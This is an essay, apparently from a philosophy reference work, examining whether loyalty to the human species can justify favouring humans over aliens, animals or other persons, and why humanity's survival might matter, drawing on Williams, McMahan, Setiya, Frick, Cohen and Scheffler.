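Williams was McMahan's doctoral supervisor at Cambridge and used to make disparaging remarks about vegetarians. In his reminiscence *Bernard Williams*, McMahan recalls that he found no good argument for eating meat but long assumed that Williams must have one. When a friend sent McMahan the text of the lecture, he was disappointed, or perhaps relieved. He thinks loyalty is the wrong kind of consideration to justify harming and killing animals.

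McMahan argues that special relations strengthen our reasons to help much more than our reasons not to harm. Shared humanity might give us more reason to rescue a severely disabled woman than an animal with similar capacities. But if she turned out not to be human, our reason not to torment or kill her would not be much weaker. McMahan also thinks that belonging to the same species is a very weak relation compared with parenthood, and he criticizes Williams for never asking how much partiality it could support.

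Williams never claimed that loyalty to our species justifies whatever we do to animals. He says that opponents of speciesism quite often have a point about particular policies, though he rejects the framework they use to make it. Grau, who defends Williams, finds the arguments against factory farming utterly convincing. But others have used the lecture in the way McMahan fears. *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a post on the animal research website Speaking of Research, imagines a visit by aliens called Gorgons and quotes Williams's closing lines about which side we are on.

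### Creatures who can answer back

Williams mentions another difference between humanism and racism, which depends on the animals we happen to live with. Oppressed human groups came of age when they began to speak for themselves and no longer relied on sympathetic members of the group that oppressed them. Other animals will never do this, so humans will always have to act as their trustees. The only question about them is how we should treat them. A white man who thinks this is the only question about women or black people is already prejudiced, because he overlooks that they have their own view of the matter.

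Sophonts could also ask why we put humans first, reject our answer and organise against us. Williams saw this, and said that anyone who thought their arrival raised only the question of how we should treat them would have badly underestimated the problem. The problem may not be new. The philosopher Stephen Clark writes that our ancestors could once talk with creatures they saw as another kind, such as Neanderthals and Denisovans. If so, humans became the only creatures able to argue when the others died out, and Williams suspects that we helped cause their extinction.

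So the difference from racism that depended on animals' silence disappears. Williams's rejection of cosmic importance is unaffected, and so is his claim that loyalty to one's species is a coherent idea. The idea becomes easier to understand, because the alien can be loyal to *his* species in exactly the same sense. But this also means that "she's one of us" gives humans no higher standing, because it is an agent-relative reason and the alien has one just like it.

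It also becomes much harder to say that the reason needs no justification. Williams admits that, as things are, we have only other humans to justify our preference to. Suppose that a human saves her fellow human from the fire, and the alien's brother asks her why. He might accept that she saved one of her own, since he would have done the same. But suppose he asks why aliens aren't allowed to vote, own land or send their children to school. "Because you aren't human" would explain the policy without giving him any reason to accept it, just as "because you aren't white" gave people no reason to accept being excluded. Williams's argument would then defend only limited favouritism, of a sort that both sides could allow each other.

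Another of Williams's suggestions might justify more than this. Even if we and the aliens shared some moral principles, these might not tell us how to live together, and the best solution might be a non-aggression pact that kept us apart. Two species with their own planets could agree to this without wronging each other. But a superchimp born in a laboratory, or a self-aware machine built here, has no other planet to go to, so keeping it apart would exclude it from the only society there is.

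The aliens' power over the humans in Williams's story also matters. He notes that people of a critical disposition tend to dislike group loyalty in dominant groups but to sympathise with it, up to a point, in subordinate ones, and he does not try to explain why. If three hundred alien refugees instead landed in a world of eight billion humans, and crowds met them with banners reading "Defend humanity", the crowds would be appealing to the same concept as Williams's resisters but would be much harder to admire. So even in his own case, an appeal to loyalty can't be the whole justification, and part of its force comes from the threat that the humans face.

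### Setiya's humanism

Kieran Setiya's *Humanism* (2018) is the most developed later version of the view. Setiya holds that we have a reason to care about human beings that does not apply to other animals, and that human beings have rights against us that other animals lack. He thinks both claims apply equally to people born with severe cognitive disabilities, whether or not they could ever have become persons, because being human is what matters.

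This conflicts with Singer's principle of equal consideration. Singer supports the principle by asking what is wrong with racism. If the answer is that racists give less weight to some individuals' interests than to others', it seems arbitrary to apply the principle only to humans. But a humanist can answer instead that racists deny some human beings the concern we should have for every human being. Someone who gives this answer can oppose racism as firmly as Singer does without accepting that animals' interests deserve equal consideration.

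That removes an argument for equal consideration, but it leaves open why being human should matter. Setiya's answer depends on a view about ethics that he also defended in *Knowing Right from Wrong* (2012). If ethical truths had nothing to do with human nature, our ways of thinking about ethics could lead us to them only by luck, and beliefs that are true by that kind of luck are not knowledge. He therefore takes seriously the idea that what we ought to do depends in part on what human beings are like. If human nature includes treating another's humanity as a reason for concern, then it can really be such a reason for us.

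Finnis and Cohen use human nature to explain a disabled woman's status. For Setiya, human nature helps determine what reasons other people have when deciding how to treat her, so it doesn't matter whether she can reason herself. This is an advantage over the appeal to species norms. Setiya's account also fills a gap in Williams's position by explaining why these reasons hold even for a human who feels no loyalty.

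An obvious objection is that human nature seems to include much that we should not act on. People everywhere find it easy to distrust outsiders, and if distrust is as natural as sympathy, it is unclear why only sympathy should give us reasons. Setiya's defenders can reply, like followers of Finnis, that what is common need not be part of our nature, and that xenophobia may be a widespread defect, like short-sightedness. But we then need a way to tell which tendencies are defects. If we decide by asking which ones are morally good, we are basing our account of human nature on our ethical beliefs, rather than basing those beliefs on human nature.

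Intelligent aliens raise a further difficulty. If our reasons depend on our nature, theirs presumably depend on their own. An alien species that evolved to hunt clever prey might have no natural tendency to care about humans, so it is unclear whether they would have any reason to spare us. We could fight them, but we might have to give up the idea that they were making a moral mistake. A humanist can avoid this conclusion by adding that self-awareness and reason give all rational beings a claim on one another, though this gives the aliens the same claim on us. Shared humanity would then give humans an extra reason to care about one another.

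## Whether favouring humans is like favouring family or country

Even if every sophont has full moral status, shared humanity might give humans an extra reason to help one another. Most people already accept that family ties give such reasons. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, imagine a man on a pier who has time to save either two drowning people or one other. Normally he ought to save the two. If the one is his brother, he may save his brother instead. But he couldn't justify saving the one by saying that the person was a man like him, or white like him. So only some ties entitle us to favour people, and we need to know whether shared humanity is one of them.

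In *The Ethics of Partiality*, Lange distinguishes partiality that morality permits from partiality that it requires. A woman may spend her Saturdays playing the drums when she could do more good at a soup kitchen, and she does no wrong if she later gives up drumming. But a mother who saves two drowning strangers instead of her own drowning child seems to wrong the child. Someone who compares humanity to a family might mean either that humans are permitted to put humans first or that they are required to.

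Neither claim implies that humans are worth more. *Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism* describes how the philosopher Samuel Scheffler rejects the view that devotion to our own people must either be an efficient way of doing good for humanity at large or show that we think them worth more than others. A father who feeds his daughter first needn't believe either, because he can think that being her father itself gives him reason to do so. A humanist can try to think the same about being human.

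### Three accounts of partiality

Bernard Williams argued that some of a person's projects give her life its meaning and make her who she is. A morality that required her to drop them whenever she could do more good elsewhere would leave her without much of a life of her own. In *Permissible Partiality, Projects, and Plural Agency*, Stroud asks what makes partiality permissible and sets special obligations aside. Projects suit this aim because we are usually permitted to abandon them. They can also include other people, since friends and couples live much of their lives as joint projects.

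This account gives most people little reason to favour a human stranger in a burning building, because their projects concern a marriage, a garden or a career, and few include everyone on Earth. A doctor who has spent her life fighting malaria might be an exception, but another doctor might have spent hers curing aliens, and would then have reason to favour them instead. Some white nationalists also care deeply about their cause, so we have to restrict the account to worthwhile projects. A humanist would then need to show that favouring human strangers is worthwhile, which was the original question.

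Scheffler instead bases partiality on relationships. He argued in 1997 that valuing a relationship for its own sake involves seeing it as a source of reasons. If a man said he valued a friendship but never thought his friend's troubles gave him special reason to help, we would doubt him. Niko Kolodny (2003) similarly understood love as a way of valuing a relationship, which explains why a mother doesn't transfer her love to a more charming child she meets.

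A relationship in this sense requires more than having something in common. People born on a Tuesday have that in common, but it doesn't give them a relationship. A librarian in Leeds and a farmer in Bolivia may never meet or hear of each other, so if they have a relationship, it must be one that holds among people generally.

One candidate for a relationship that might justify loyalty to humans is what T. M. Scanlon called mutual recognition. People in this relationship don't lie to, cheat or exploit one another, and Scanlon thought it worth seeking for its own sake. Vandieken (2022) notes that Scheffler doubted whether such a relationship could explain what morality requires. Even if it can, it doesn't support loyalty to the species, because an honest alien could take part in it and a newborn human could not.

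Families suggest a better reply, because relatives sometimes seem to owe each other something before they have any shared life. A man who discovers that he has a half-sister in another country may feel that he has a reason to help her, though they have never spoken. But this kind of reason weakens quickly as the relation becomes more distant. Few people would do much more for a fourth cousin than for anyone else, and the Bolivian farmer is a far more distant cousin than that. We also share ancestors with chimpanzees, so a tie based on ancestry would extend beyond humanity.

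Keller (2013), in *Partiality*, rejects both of these accounts because he thinks they misdescribe what it is like to act well towards someone close to us. When a woman sits up all night with a sick friend, she is normally thinking about her friend, and not about her projects or their friendship. Keller concludes that her reason comes from the value of the friend herself. The friendship is a background condition that explains why the friend's value gives this reason to her and not to everybody. (Defenders of the relationship account reply that valuing a relationship can consist largely in focusing on the other person.)

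Keller accepts that a friend and a stranger can have the same value, but he thinks people should respond to that value differently depending on how they are related to the person who has it. In a statement on Zeringue's blog (2013), he identified this value as the one individuals have as persons. The alien in the fire has it too. If a human rescuer should still respond more strongly to the human, then belonging to the same species must be the right sort of background condition, and nothing in Keller's account implies that it is.

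Lange reports the objection that if a relationship is needed before someone's value gives us reasons, strangers may have no claims on us at all. We wanted to explain only why their claims are weaker, so Keller's account has to allow for reasons to help anyone in danger, including the alien.

### The species bond in Nozick and Midgley

In a 1983 review of Tom Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights*, which attributes equal inherent value to many animals, the American philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that belonging to the same species might be a tie that justifies partiality. Milburn (2017), in *Robert Nozick on nonhuman animals*, quotes his suggestion that members of any species "may legitimately give their fellows more weight" than an impartial standpoint would give them. Nozick added that lions, if they were moral agents, could put other lions first without deserving criticism.

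This principle is fair to aliens, since it lets them favour one another too, but Nozick offered very little support for it. He also suggested that we see human and animal lives against different backgrounds, like two tapestries, with the human one being richer. If this is a reason to favour humans over animals, it could also be a reason to favour aliens over us, because an ancient alien civilisation might have a richer tapestry than ours. Milburn considers both arguments poor and notes that Nozick recognised their weakness.

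Nozick attributed the lack of a theory of why species matters to nobody having tried very hard to produce one, because the issue hadn't seemed pressing. Peter Singer replied in The New York Review of Books in 2003 that many people had tried in the twenty years since, and that their failure made it increasingly likely that no such theory exists. Their failure is some evidence for this, but not much, since philosophers have no agreed theory of partiality within families either, and few conclude that parents should stop favouring their children. However, we are much more confident that favouring one's children is justified than that favouring one's species is, so the lack of a theory weakens the case for species loyalty more.

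In *Animals and Why They Matter* (1983), the British philosopher Mary Midgley argued that humans are bond-forming creatures, and that a preference for our own species is natural and found in every culture. She compared it with parents' special concern for their children, which we have good reason to respect even though it can conflict with justice to outsiders. She also rejected the parallel with racism, because we don't need to know a person's race to know how to treat her, but we do need to know an unfamiliar animal's species before we can house it.

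Midgley was right about the animal, but this only shows that members of different species have different needs. An alien who breathes methane needs a different hospital room from a human patient, but it doesn't follow that he should wait longer for it. The fact that the preference is natural is also weak support for it because, as in the objection to Setiya, distrust of outsiders may be just as natural. Jaquet has linked speciesism to tribalism.

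Midgley didn't think the bond was exclusive. She noted that humans have always lived in mixed communities with dogs, horses and other animals, and that children readily make friends with them. This part of her account is more helpful for thinking about sophonts, because if humans can form strong bonds with creatures who never learn to talk, they could presumably form them with talking aliens too.

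### Race, nation and species

In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan accepts that some relations give people special reasons, and asks how membership of the same species compares with them. Almost everyone thinks that being someone's parent matters in itself. Hardly anyone thinks it matters in itself that two beings are both animals, and most people now regard shared race as a bad basis for loyalty. McMahan argues that shared species is most like shared race. It is just a matter of ancestry, genes or the ability to interbreed, he says, and not a close personal relation. Nor does it consist in shared values, because some severely disabled humans can't share our values any more than animals can.

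Singer also objects that people who compare humanity with a family usually say nothing about race, a group larger than a family but smaller than humanity. He thinks an argument that justifies favouring both relatives and humanity should also justify favouring our own race, and that if it fails for race, it is unclear how it can work for species.

But someone can be loyal to a small group and a large one without being loyal to every group of intermediate size. A woman called Jones may owe something special to her sister and to her fellow citizens without owing anything special to the world's other Joneses, a group larger than her family and smaller than her nation. So the humanist can favour humans without favouring his own race, as long as he can identify something that humans share with one another and that members of a race, as such, do not.

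Loyalty to our species might resemble loyalty to a nation, and Williams compared it with loyalty to an ethnic or cultural group. Fellow citizens make laws together, pay into the same public funds and depend on the same courts, which helps to explain why a state may give pensions only to its own citizens. But these arrangements don't give individuals much reason to favour compatriots in an emergency. If a British lifeboat crew let two French sailors drown in order to save one Briton, most people in Britain would be ashamed of them. Humanity has few institutions comparable to a state's, so if species loyalty works like national loyalty, it should be weakest in cases like the burning building.

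Some people defend national loyalty by its effects. McMahan, in *The ethics of killing*, accepts that national solidarity often motivates people to do at least as much for one another as impartial morality requires. Loyalty to our species might similarly encourage us to look after severely disabled people. But McMahan points out that nations often strengthen their solidarity by despising foreigners, and he thinks species loyalty makes us indifferent to animals. Since we harm vastly more animals than there are severely disabled people, he doubts that its overall effect is good. Species loyalty would have a further bad effect on sophonts, because a superchimp, presumably unlike a pig, could understand that people regarded him as second best.

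#### A common history

Pugh and colleagues agree with McMahan that species membership doesn't matter in itself. To see what else might, they start with the philosopher John Cottingham, who thought a form of partiality is defensible if it belongs in most plausible blueprints for human flourishing. He thought racial partiality fails this test because people flourish more without it. Pugh and colleagues object that this makes the wrongness of racism depend on whether it happens to reduce flourishing. If a racist society gave its members better chances to flourish, Cottingham would seem to have no objection to it.

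They therefore consider whether the tie between humans could have final value. They suggest that humans share a biological and cultural history in which they developed the capacities that make them persons. Chimpanzees share some of our past, but not the part in which we developed these capacities.

This gives the humanist an answer to the comparison with racism. These capacities developed in humanity as a whole, and no race has a separate claim to them. However, a shared history can also unite smaller groups, and Pugh and colleagues mention that Thomas Hurka appeals to one in his defence of nationalism. It can unite larger groups too. Much of the history in which our minds developed happened before our ancestors separated from those of the Neanderthals, so a surviving Neanderthal would have a good claim to share it. A machine that had learned to think from human books might have some claim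 to the cultural part of that history.

It is also odd to credit today's humans with this history. Neither the stranger in the fire nor the rescuer helped develop human reason, though their remote ancestors did. Two old soldiers may owe each other something for what they went through together, but it is less clear that their great-grandchildren do. Pugh and colleagues offer only a sketch, and admit that if nobody can defend it, partiality for humanity may be no better than racism or sexism.

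#### Cooperation and dependence

Cooperation seems a poor basis for saying that humans owe one another more than they owe non-humans. Billions of people do benefit one another without meeting, as a coffee drinker in Oslo and a grower in Ethiopia do. But the people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean refuse contact with outsiders, and it would be wrong to give their lives less weight in a rescue because they don't trade. If cooperation were the basis, an alien who had supplied our hospitals for years would have a stronger claim to our help than they do.

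Humans also depend on one another. We all rely on the same atmosphere and can catch many of the same diseases, and in old age we will rely on strangers' children to keep essential services running. An alien family living in Oslo would soon share most of this dependence, while a human colony on a distant planet might share none of it. Cooperation and mutual dependence may well give people special reasons to favour those they cooperate with or depend on, but those others need not be human.

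#### A shared form of life

Eva Kittay and Stephen Mulhall think humans share a form of life that includes language, family and fear of death. Mulhall holds that recognising someone as human means seeing her as a fellow creature with a claim on us. He thinks this applies even to a woman too disabled to take part in that form of life, because her disability is a misfortune that could befall any human.

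McMahan replies that if someone has a claim on us because she shares our life, it shouldn't matter why another individual can't share it. We also can't make disabled people share our life just by treating them as if they did. In the recent past many societies hid them away in grim institutions, and their status was surely no lower then.

If the requirements are loose enough for every human to take part, some animals also qualify. McMahan quotes the philosopher George Pitcher's memoir of two dogs that he and his partner loved as surrogate children. All their friends knew the dogs. A guide dog can lead its owner safely through a city. People with the most severe forms of psychopathy may reason well but be less capable of emotional intimacy than some dogs.

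McMahan also points out that people can share a form of life to different degrees. He imagines an African tribe of hunter-gatherers whose language and culture are completely strange to him, and many of whom have sickle-cell anaemia, a disease he couldn't have inherited. If claims on us depend on a shared life and shared vulnerability, the tribe's claims on him would be weaker than his neighbours', even when his neighbours suffered less, which is very hard to accept.

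A humanist can answer that people in every culture share a few experiences, such as helpless infancy, ageing and grief. These may be enough for a sense of fellowship, but many imaginable aliens would share them too. Fellowship on this basis might exclude a machine that never ages or grieves, but the reason would be how it lives rather than its species.

In *Permissible Killing and the Irrelevance of Being Human*, Kumar argues that species can matter in more plausible ways than McMahan allows. The paper is about whether being human affects when we may kill someone. Even if it does, this may only be a reason to protect all humans, which is compatible with protecting all sophonts equally.

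*Partiality and Meaning* (2025) offers another explanation of why friendship supports partiality and racism doesn't. It proposes that legitimate partiality is meaningful, and that meaning involves going beyond our own limits to connect with something valuable outside ourselves. Loyalty to humanity could be meaningful in this way for a villager who used to care only about her village. It is less likely to be for someone who has lived among aliens and decides to care only about humans, because his concern would narrow.

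### A sophont in the family

At present, people's relatives and fellow citizens are all human, so loyalty to family or country rarely conflicts with loyalty to the species. In a society that included non-human persons, these loyalties would often conflict.

Suppose a woman adopts an alien baby whose parents have died. Twelve years later, during a flood, she can save either her daughter or a human tourist she has never met. All three accounts of partiality support saving the daughter. Raising her has been the mother's main project, they have a loving relationship, and the mother cares about the girl herself. Few people would blame the mother for saving her, or think that she had betrayed her species.

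A humanist can agree, since being someone's mother may outweigh being of the same species. Suppose instead that the woman has two adopted children of the same age, one human and one alien, and can reach only one of them. If shared species gives her any extra reason, it should now lead her to choose the human child, but it would be terrible for her to reason this way.

This doesn't quite prove that species never matters, because something that makes no difference in one setting can still matter in another (Kagan's point about the additive fallacy). Common humanity might substitute for closer ties when there aren't any. Two Danes who meet on a bus in Peru may help each other because they are Danish, though being Danish would give them no special claim on each other at home. If species loyalty works like this, it may give a human some reason to prefer a human stranger to an alien stranger, but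 that reason should disappear as she gets to know the alien.

Neighbours and fellow citizens could also be non-human. An alien nurse might have lived on the same street for twenty years, paid her taxes and sat on the board of the local school. If people may favour members of their community, her neighbours may do more for her than for a human on another continent. If her government gave pensions to its human citizens before its alien ones, it would wrong people to whom it owed equal treatment.

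Jeske (2024), in *The scope and limits of partiality*, argues that we have fundamental reasons both to care for our intimates, who can include non-human animals, and to help persons in need, whether we know them or not. The nurse's neighbours might have more reason to pay for a distant human child's malaria treatment than to buy the nurse a birthday present, because the child needs help more. The same would be true if the child were an alien.

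### The rescue with numbers

We can describe the strength of species loyalty by asking how many aliens a rescuer would leave behind to save one human. Suppose a human rescuer can save either one human or *n* aliens. She gives a human life the weight *w* and each alien life the weight 1, and adds up the weights on each side. She saves the human if *n* is less than *w*, and the aliens if *n* is greater than *w*. If *w* is 5, she saves one human over four aliens, has no preference when there are five, and saves six aliens over one human.

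Suppose *w* is 5 and she can save either three aliens or one human. If partiality is only permitted, *w* is the greatest weight she may use, so she may save either the human or the aliens. If partiality is a duty, she must save the human.

An alien rescuer can reason the same way in favour of aliens. If he gives an alien life a weight of 5 and a human life a weight of 1, he saves one alien over four humans. The two rescuers don't contradict each other, because each can accept that everyone may favour their own species. A rescuer from a third species has no such reason to favour either group and gives every life the same weight, so she saves the larger group, or tosses a coin if there is one stranger on each side.

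A difference in moral status would affect all three rescuers. The table shows how many aliens it takes to balance one human for each rescuer. It assumes that loyalty and status each multiply a life's weight by 5, and together multiply it by 25.

| Rescuer | Loyalty only | Higher human status only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Alien | 1/5 | 5 | 1 |
| Third species | 1 | 5 | 5 |

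The figure of one fifth means that five humans balance one alien. When both factors apply, the alien rescuer is indifferent between one human and one alien only because his loyalty happens to cancel the human's higher status. The third-species rescuer's figure gives the effect of status alone, and dividing the human rescuer's figure by it gives the effect of loyalty.

Defenders of species partiality usually give it very little weight. Pugh and colleagues suggest that reasons based on what each being is like may take absolute priority over reasons of partiality. In that case, *w* is barely above 1. The rescuer may save one human over one alien, but she must save two aliens over one human. McMahan thinks that even if shared species did matter, it would justify doing only "marginally more" for humans. This partiality is much weaker than that of the man on the pier, who may save his brother over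 two strangers.

A larger weight is hard to defend because it would presumably apply to lesser harms too. If *w* were 2, a human doctor with one dose of painkiller would be allowed to spare a human stranger six weeks of pain rather than an alien stranger eleven weeks of the same pain. Many people would let her do this for her own son. They would be much less comfortable if her only reason was that the patient was human.

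Large weights can also be self-defeating. Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that when several people each give priority to their own, the result can be worse for everyone they favour. Suppose a human rescuer is at one fire and an alien rescuer is at another, and each gives members of their own species five times the weight of the other. The human can save one human or four aliens, and the alien can save one alien or four humans. Each saves their own, so one human and one alien survive. If each had saved the larger group, four humans and four aliens would have survived.

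The same thing happens whenever the larger group has more than one member but fewer than *w*. This doesn't show that loyalty is wrong, because each rescuer, acting alone, still helps their own species most by saving its member. But it gives loyal humans and loyal aliens a good reason to agree in advance that rescuers will always save the larger number. People who cared deeply about their own species might therefore choose to set up an impartial rescue service.

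### What loyalty leaves untouched

Partiality normally guides whom we help and doesn't allow us to violate other people's rights. A father may spend his savings on his daughter's operation even if the money could have saved two other children, but he may not rob a stranger or force him to work unpaid to fund it. The stranger's rights not to be robbed, enslaved or killed don't depend on his relationship to the father. Similarly, loyalty to humanity couldn't justify taking the aliens' land or using them in dangerous experiments. Pugh and colleagues hold that we have reasons of partiality to favour humans only once we have met our more stringent duties to non-human persons.

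The limits aren't completely fixed. Lange notes that some philosophers think people may harm a stranger to help someone close to them in cases where they may not do so to help another stranger. Perhaps a mother may knock a bystander over and break his wrist if that is the only way to reach her drowning child. But if shared species is a far weaker tie than parenthood, it should loosen the rule against harming others far less. It is hard to believe that she may break an alien's wrist to rescue a human stranger but not a human's wrist to rescue an alien.

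Many people also have jobs in which they must not favour even their own families. A judge must not give his brother a lighter sentence, and a surgeon must not move her cousin up the waiting list. If aliens pay taxes and obey the law, human judges, surgeons and firefighters owe them the same impartiality. The human rescuer may therefore favour the human stranger only if she happens to be passing, and should treat the two alike if she is on duty.

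Even small preferences can be unfair when enough people have them. Lange describes this problem, which philosophers call the distributive objection. In a society of three people, two become friends and take on special duties to each other. The third now loses out whenever one of the friends has to choose between helping him and helping the other friend, even though they don't owe him any less than before.

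Within families, these losses partly cancel out, because people who lose out to someone else's relatives are favoured by their own. Species loyalty could balance out in a similar way between two species of equal numbers and power, but not between three hundred alien refugees and eight billion humans. If rescuers turned up at random, fewer than one in twenty million would be an alien, so a rule that let everyone break ties in favour of their own species would almost always work against the refugees. The same would be true if employers and landlords used species to choose between equally good applicants.

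Another difficulty for a *duty* of species loyalty is that nobody chooses to be human. Lange calls this the voluntarist objection, and it also applies to the duties of grown children to their parents. But parents have usually done a great deal for their children, while most humans have done nothing in particular for one another. A permission to favour humans is easier to defend, since nobody has to use it.

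Within these limits, species loyalty would still allow a private person to choose a human stranger over an alien one when their needs are equal and neither is closer to her in any other way. She could perhaps leave her money to a charity for human orphans, if alien orphans had enough help elsewhere. She would have to accept that aliens may do the same for their own kind, and she might have to give up the preference if it left a small minority with nobody to help them.

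But someone can be loyal to humanity without favouring individual humans. A woman may work for years to keep her football club going without thinking that she should rescue its supporters before anyone else. Someone could devote her life to preserving human languages or securing humanity's future, and still toss a coin between the two strangers in the fire. Williams's account of projects explains that kind of devotion well, even though it gave her little reason to prefer the human stranger.

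## Reasons to want humanity to survive

Someone who devotes her life to securing humanity's future must think its end would be a loss. If a catastrophe killed everyone, the most obvious loss would be the deaths of more than eight billion people. But Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. If humanity survives, though, other people will outlive them, and we need to know why that matters.

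Suppose that everyone now alive freely decides not to have children. The last people live long and comfortable lives, and by about 2150 nobody is left. Nobody is killed or dies early, so if this extinction is bad, it must be bad for some other reason. Some proposed reasons concern good things that humanity's survival would bring about, and they would apply to any beings who brought about the same things. Others concern humanity itself, though philosophers disagree about what the word "humanity" refers to (Finneron-Burns 2024, *'Humanity'*).

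### The argument from additional lives

One reason to regret the quiet ending is that it prevents an enormous number of people from ever living. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, examines this thought before offering an alternative to it. The argument has two premises:

1. Other things being equal, we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives that are ever lived.
2. If humanity survives for a long time, far more happy lives will be lived than if it dies out soon.
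3. So, other things being equal, we have reason to ensure that humanity survives for a long time.

If ten billion people were alive at any time and each lived for a century, a million years would contain a hundred trillion lives. On this argument, if a catastrophe killed everyone now alive, their deaths would be a tiny part of the total loss.

The argument depends on how many happy lives there are, not on when people live them. In 1978 the American philosopher Gregory Kavka compared a case with one inhabited planet to a case with two, and treated having more people at once as equivalent to having more generations. Suppose that ten billion people could live on Earth for the next two thousand years, or on each of two planets for the next one thousand. Both futures contain the same number of lives, so if the lives are equally happy, the argument gives us no reason to prefer either.

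Most of us do not think the value of humanity's survival lies in the number of happy lives it would add. If governments abandoned a plan to settle Mars, we might be disappointed, but we wouldn't regard their decision as anything like extinction, even if Mars would have held as many happy people as Earth. A defender of the argument could reply that later generations learn from earlier ones, whereas people on a second planet would live alongside us. That may be true, but it appeals to the benefits of a longer history, not to the number of lives.

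### Making people happy and making happy people

The first premise also conflicts with a common view about having children. When a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy, few people think that the child's missed happiness counts against their decision, though most think that the prospect of a child suffering terribly does count against having her. The philosopher Jan Narveson described the underlying idea by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. John Broome, who later criticised this idea, called it the intuition of neutrality.

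It is surprisingly hard to say what "neutral" means here. Frick uses three populations, in which each number measures how well one person's life goes:

- R = (5, 3, 5, nobody)
- S = (5, 3, 5, 3)
- T = (5, 3, 5, 5)

The first three people have the same lives in R, S and T. The fourth person does not exist in R, has a decent life in S and has a better one in T. Suppose that adding her is neutral, meaning that the world is exactly as good with her as without her. Then S and T are each exactly as good as R, so they must be exactly as good as each other. But T is clearly better than S, because the fourth person is better off in T and nobody is worse off. So "neutral" cannot mean "equally good".

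We might say instead that R and S cannot be compared so precisely. A holiday in the mountains may be neither better nor worse than a holiday by the sea, without the two being equally good. If the mountain hotel cuts its price a little, the mountain holiday improves but may still not be better than the one by the sea. Similarly, T could be better than S even though neither is better or worse than R.

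Broome's "greediness objection" is that neutrality of this sort can cancel out real harms. Suppose there is a further population, U = (5, 3, 4, 5). U is better than S, since its lives, from worst to best, score 3, 4, 5 and 5, while those in S score 3, 3, 5 and 5. If adding the fourth person is neutral, S is not worse than R. It follows that U is not worse than R, because if R were better than U, and U better than S, R would be better than S. But moving from R to U makes the third person worse off and adds a happy person. A harm combined with a neutral addition should be bad overall, yet neutrality implies that this one is not.

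One way to keep the intuition is to apply it to our reasons for acting rather than to the ranking of populations. We have reason to keep a promise once we have made it, but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. Frick has suggested that other people's happiness gives us reasons that are conditional in the same way. If the fourth person is going to exist, we have reason to make her life go well, which favours U over S. But her happiness gives us no reason to create her, so it cannot justify harming the third person, and we should choose R over U. These choices would be odd if we were ranking worlds from best to worst, but they are less so if what we owe people depends on who will exist whatever we do.

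The drawback of this approach is that the happiness of future people no longer explains why the quiet ending would be bad. Anyone who accepts the approach and still regrets that ending needs a different explanation.

### Humanity as valuable for its own sake

Frick's explanation is that humanity itself has final value, and that the fitting response is to try to sustain it. According to Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024), Frick compares humanity with wonders of nature, great works of art and cultures, which also seem valuable for their own sake.

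Valuing something does not always mean producing as much of it as possible. T. M. Scanlon pointed out that a man who betrayed one friend to make several new ones would not be showing how much he valued friendship. A woman who loves the Welsh language wants people to go on speaking it, but she needn't want there to be as many Welsh speakers as possible. If humanity's value is like this, we have reason to keep humanity going but not to increase the number of people, which would explain why abandoning Mars seems so different from dying out.

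Frick thinks humanity's value gives us reason to help it flourish, not merely to see that it "grimly soldiers on". If future lives would not be worth living, he thinks the reason to ensure humanity's survival would presumably be outweighed or cancelled.

The account leaves open what makes humanity valuable in this way. If humanity is valuable because humans reason, love one another and make music, it seems that any species with these abilities would have the same value, and we would have no special reason to care that *humanity* survives. Humanity's history might be a better answer. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argued that a thing can be valuable for its own sake partly because of how it came about. No other species could have composed Bach's cantatas or abolished the Atlantic slave trade. Humans also ran that trade, so an appeal to history has to include the crimes. But a person can value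 her country's history for its own sake while being ashamed of much of it, and we may be able to value humanity's history in the same way.

Unlike a painting, which usually survives if people leave it alone, humanity survives only if some people become pregnant, give birth and spend years bringing up children. In the quiet ending nobody wants to do this, and it would be monstrous to force anyone. So humanity's final value, if it has any, might give people a reason to have children without making it wrong for them to refuse. The quiet ending could then be a great loss without anyone being to blame for it.

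### Conserving what we already have

The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a similar attitude in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2012). He thought valuing a thing involves wanting *it* to go on existing, not just wanting the world to contain as much value as possible. Someone with this attitude would not demolish a village's medieval church to build a slightly more beautiful one. She might accept a much better replacement, because her bias towards existing things can be outweighed.

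Mogensen presents Cohen and Frick as representing one approach, on which it is fitting to conserve humanity. Frick needs to show that humanity has final value, whereas Cohen explains why existing valuable things have a special claim on us. Suppose we could create a species just as valuable as humanity on an empty planet. Cohen's bias towards existing value gives us no reason to create it, though it does give us a reason not to let humanity disappear. This matches how most people feel about the past, since they don't mourn all the splendid species that might have evolved but never did.

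But it is less clear what we conserve when we conserve humanity. A village church may still have much of its original stone after a century, but after a century or two every person now alive will have been replaced. Humanity is more like an orchestra, which continues under the same name with different players. We value orchestras partly because new players learn from older ones and carry on a way of playing. Cohen's attitude therefore seems to support continuity between generations as well as more humans existing. A thousand babies raised by robots on a distant planet, knowing nothing of us, would be human, but they might conserve little of what we valued.

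### What our own lives gain from future people

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler begins from the attitudes we already have. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks us to imagine that we will each live a normal lifespan but know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our death. Many people would lose interest in some of what they now do. A scientist might see little point in starting research that could take fifty years to produce a cure for cancer, and few people would campaign to reform the constitution.

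Since the asteroid would also kill people we love, Scheffler offers a second case, borrowed from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile but nobody dies early. He suspects that even activities with no obvious link to the future, such as writing novels, studying history or enjoying good food, would seem less worthwhile. Hiller (2023) reports in *Valuing the “Afterlife”* that Scheffler concludes that the existence of future people we will never know matters more to us, in some respects, than our own survival. Most of us carry on with our projects even though we all know that we will die.

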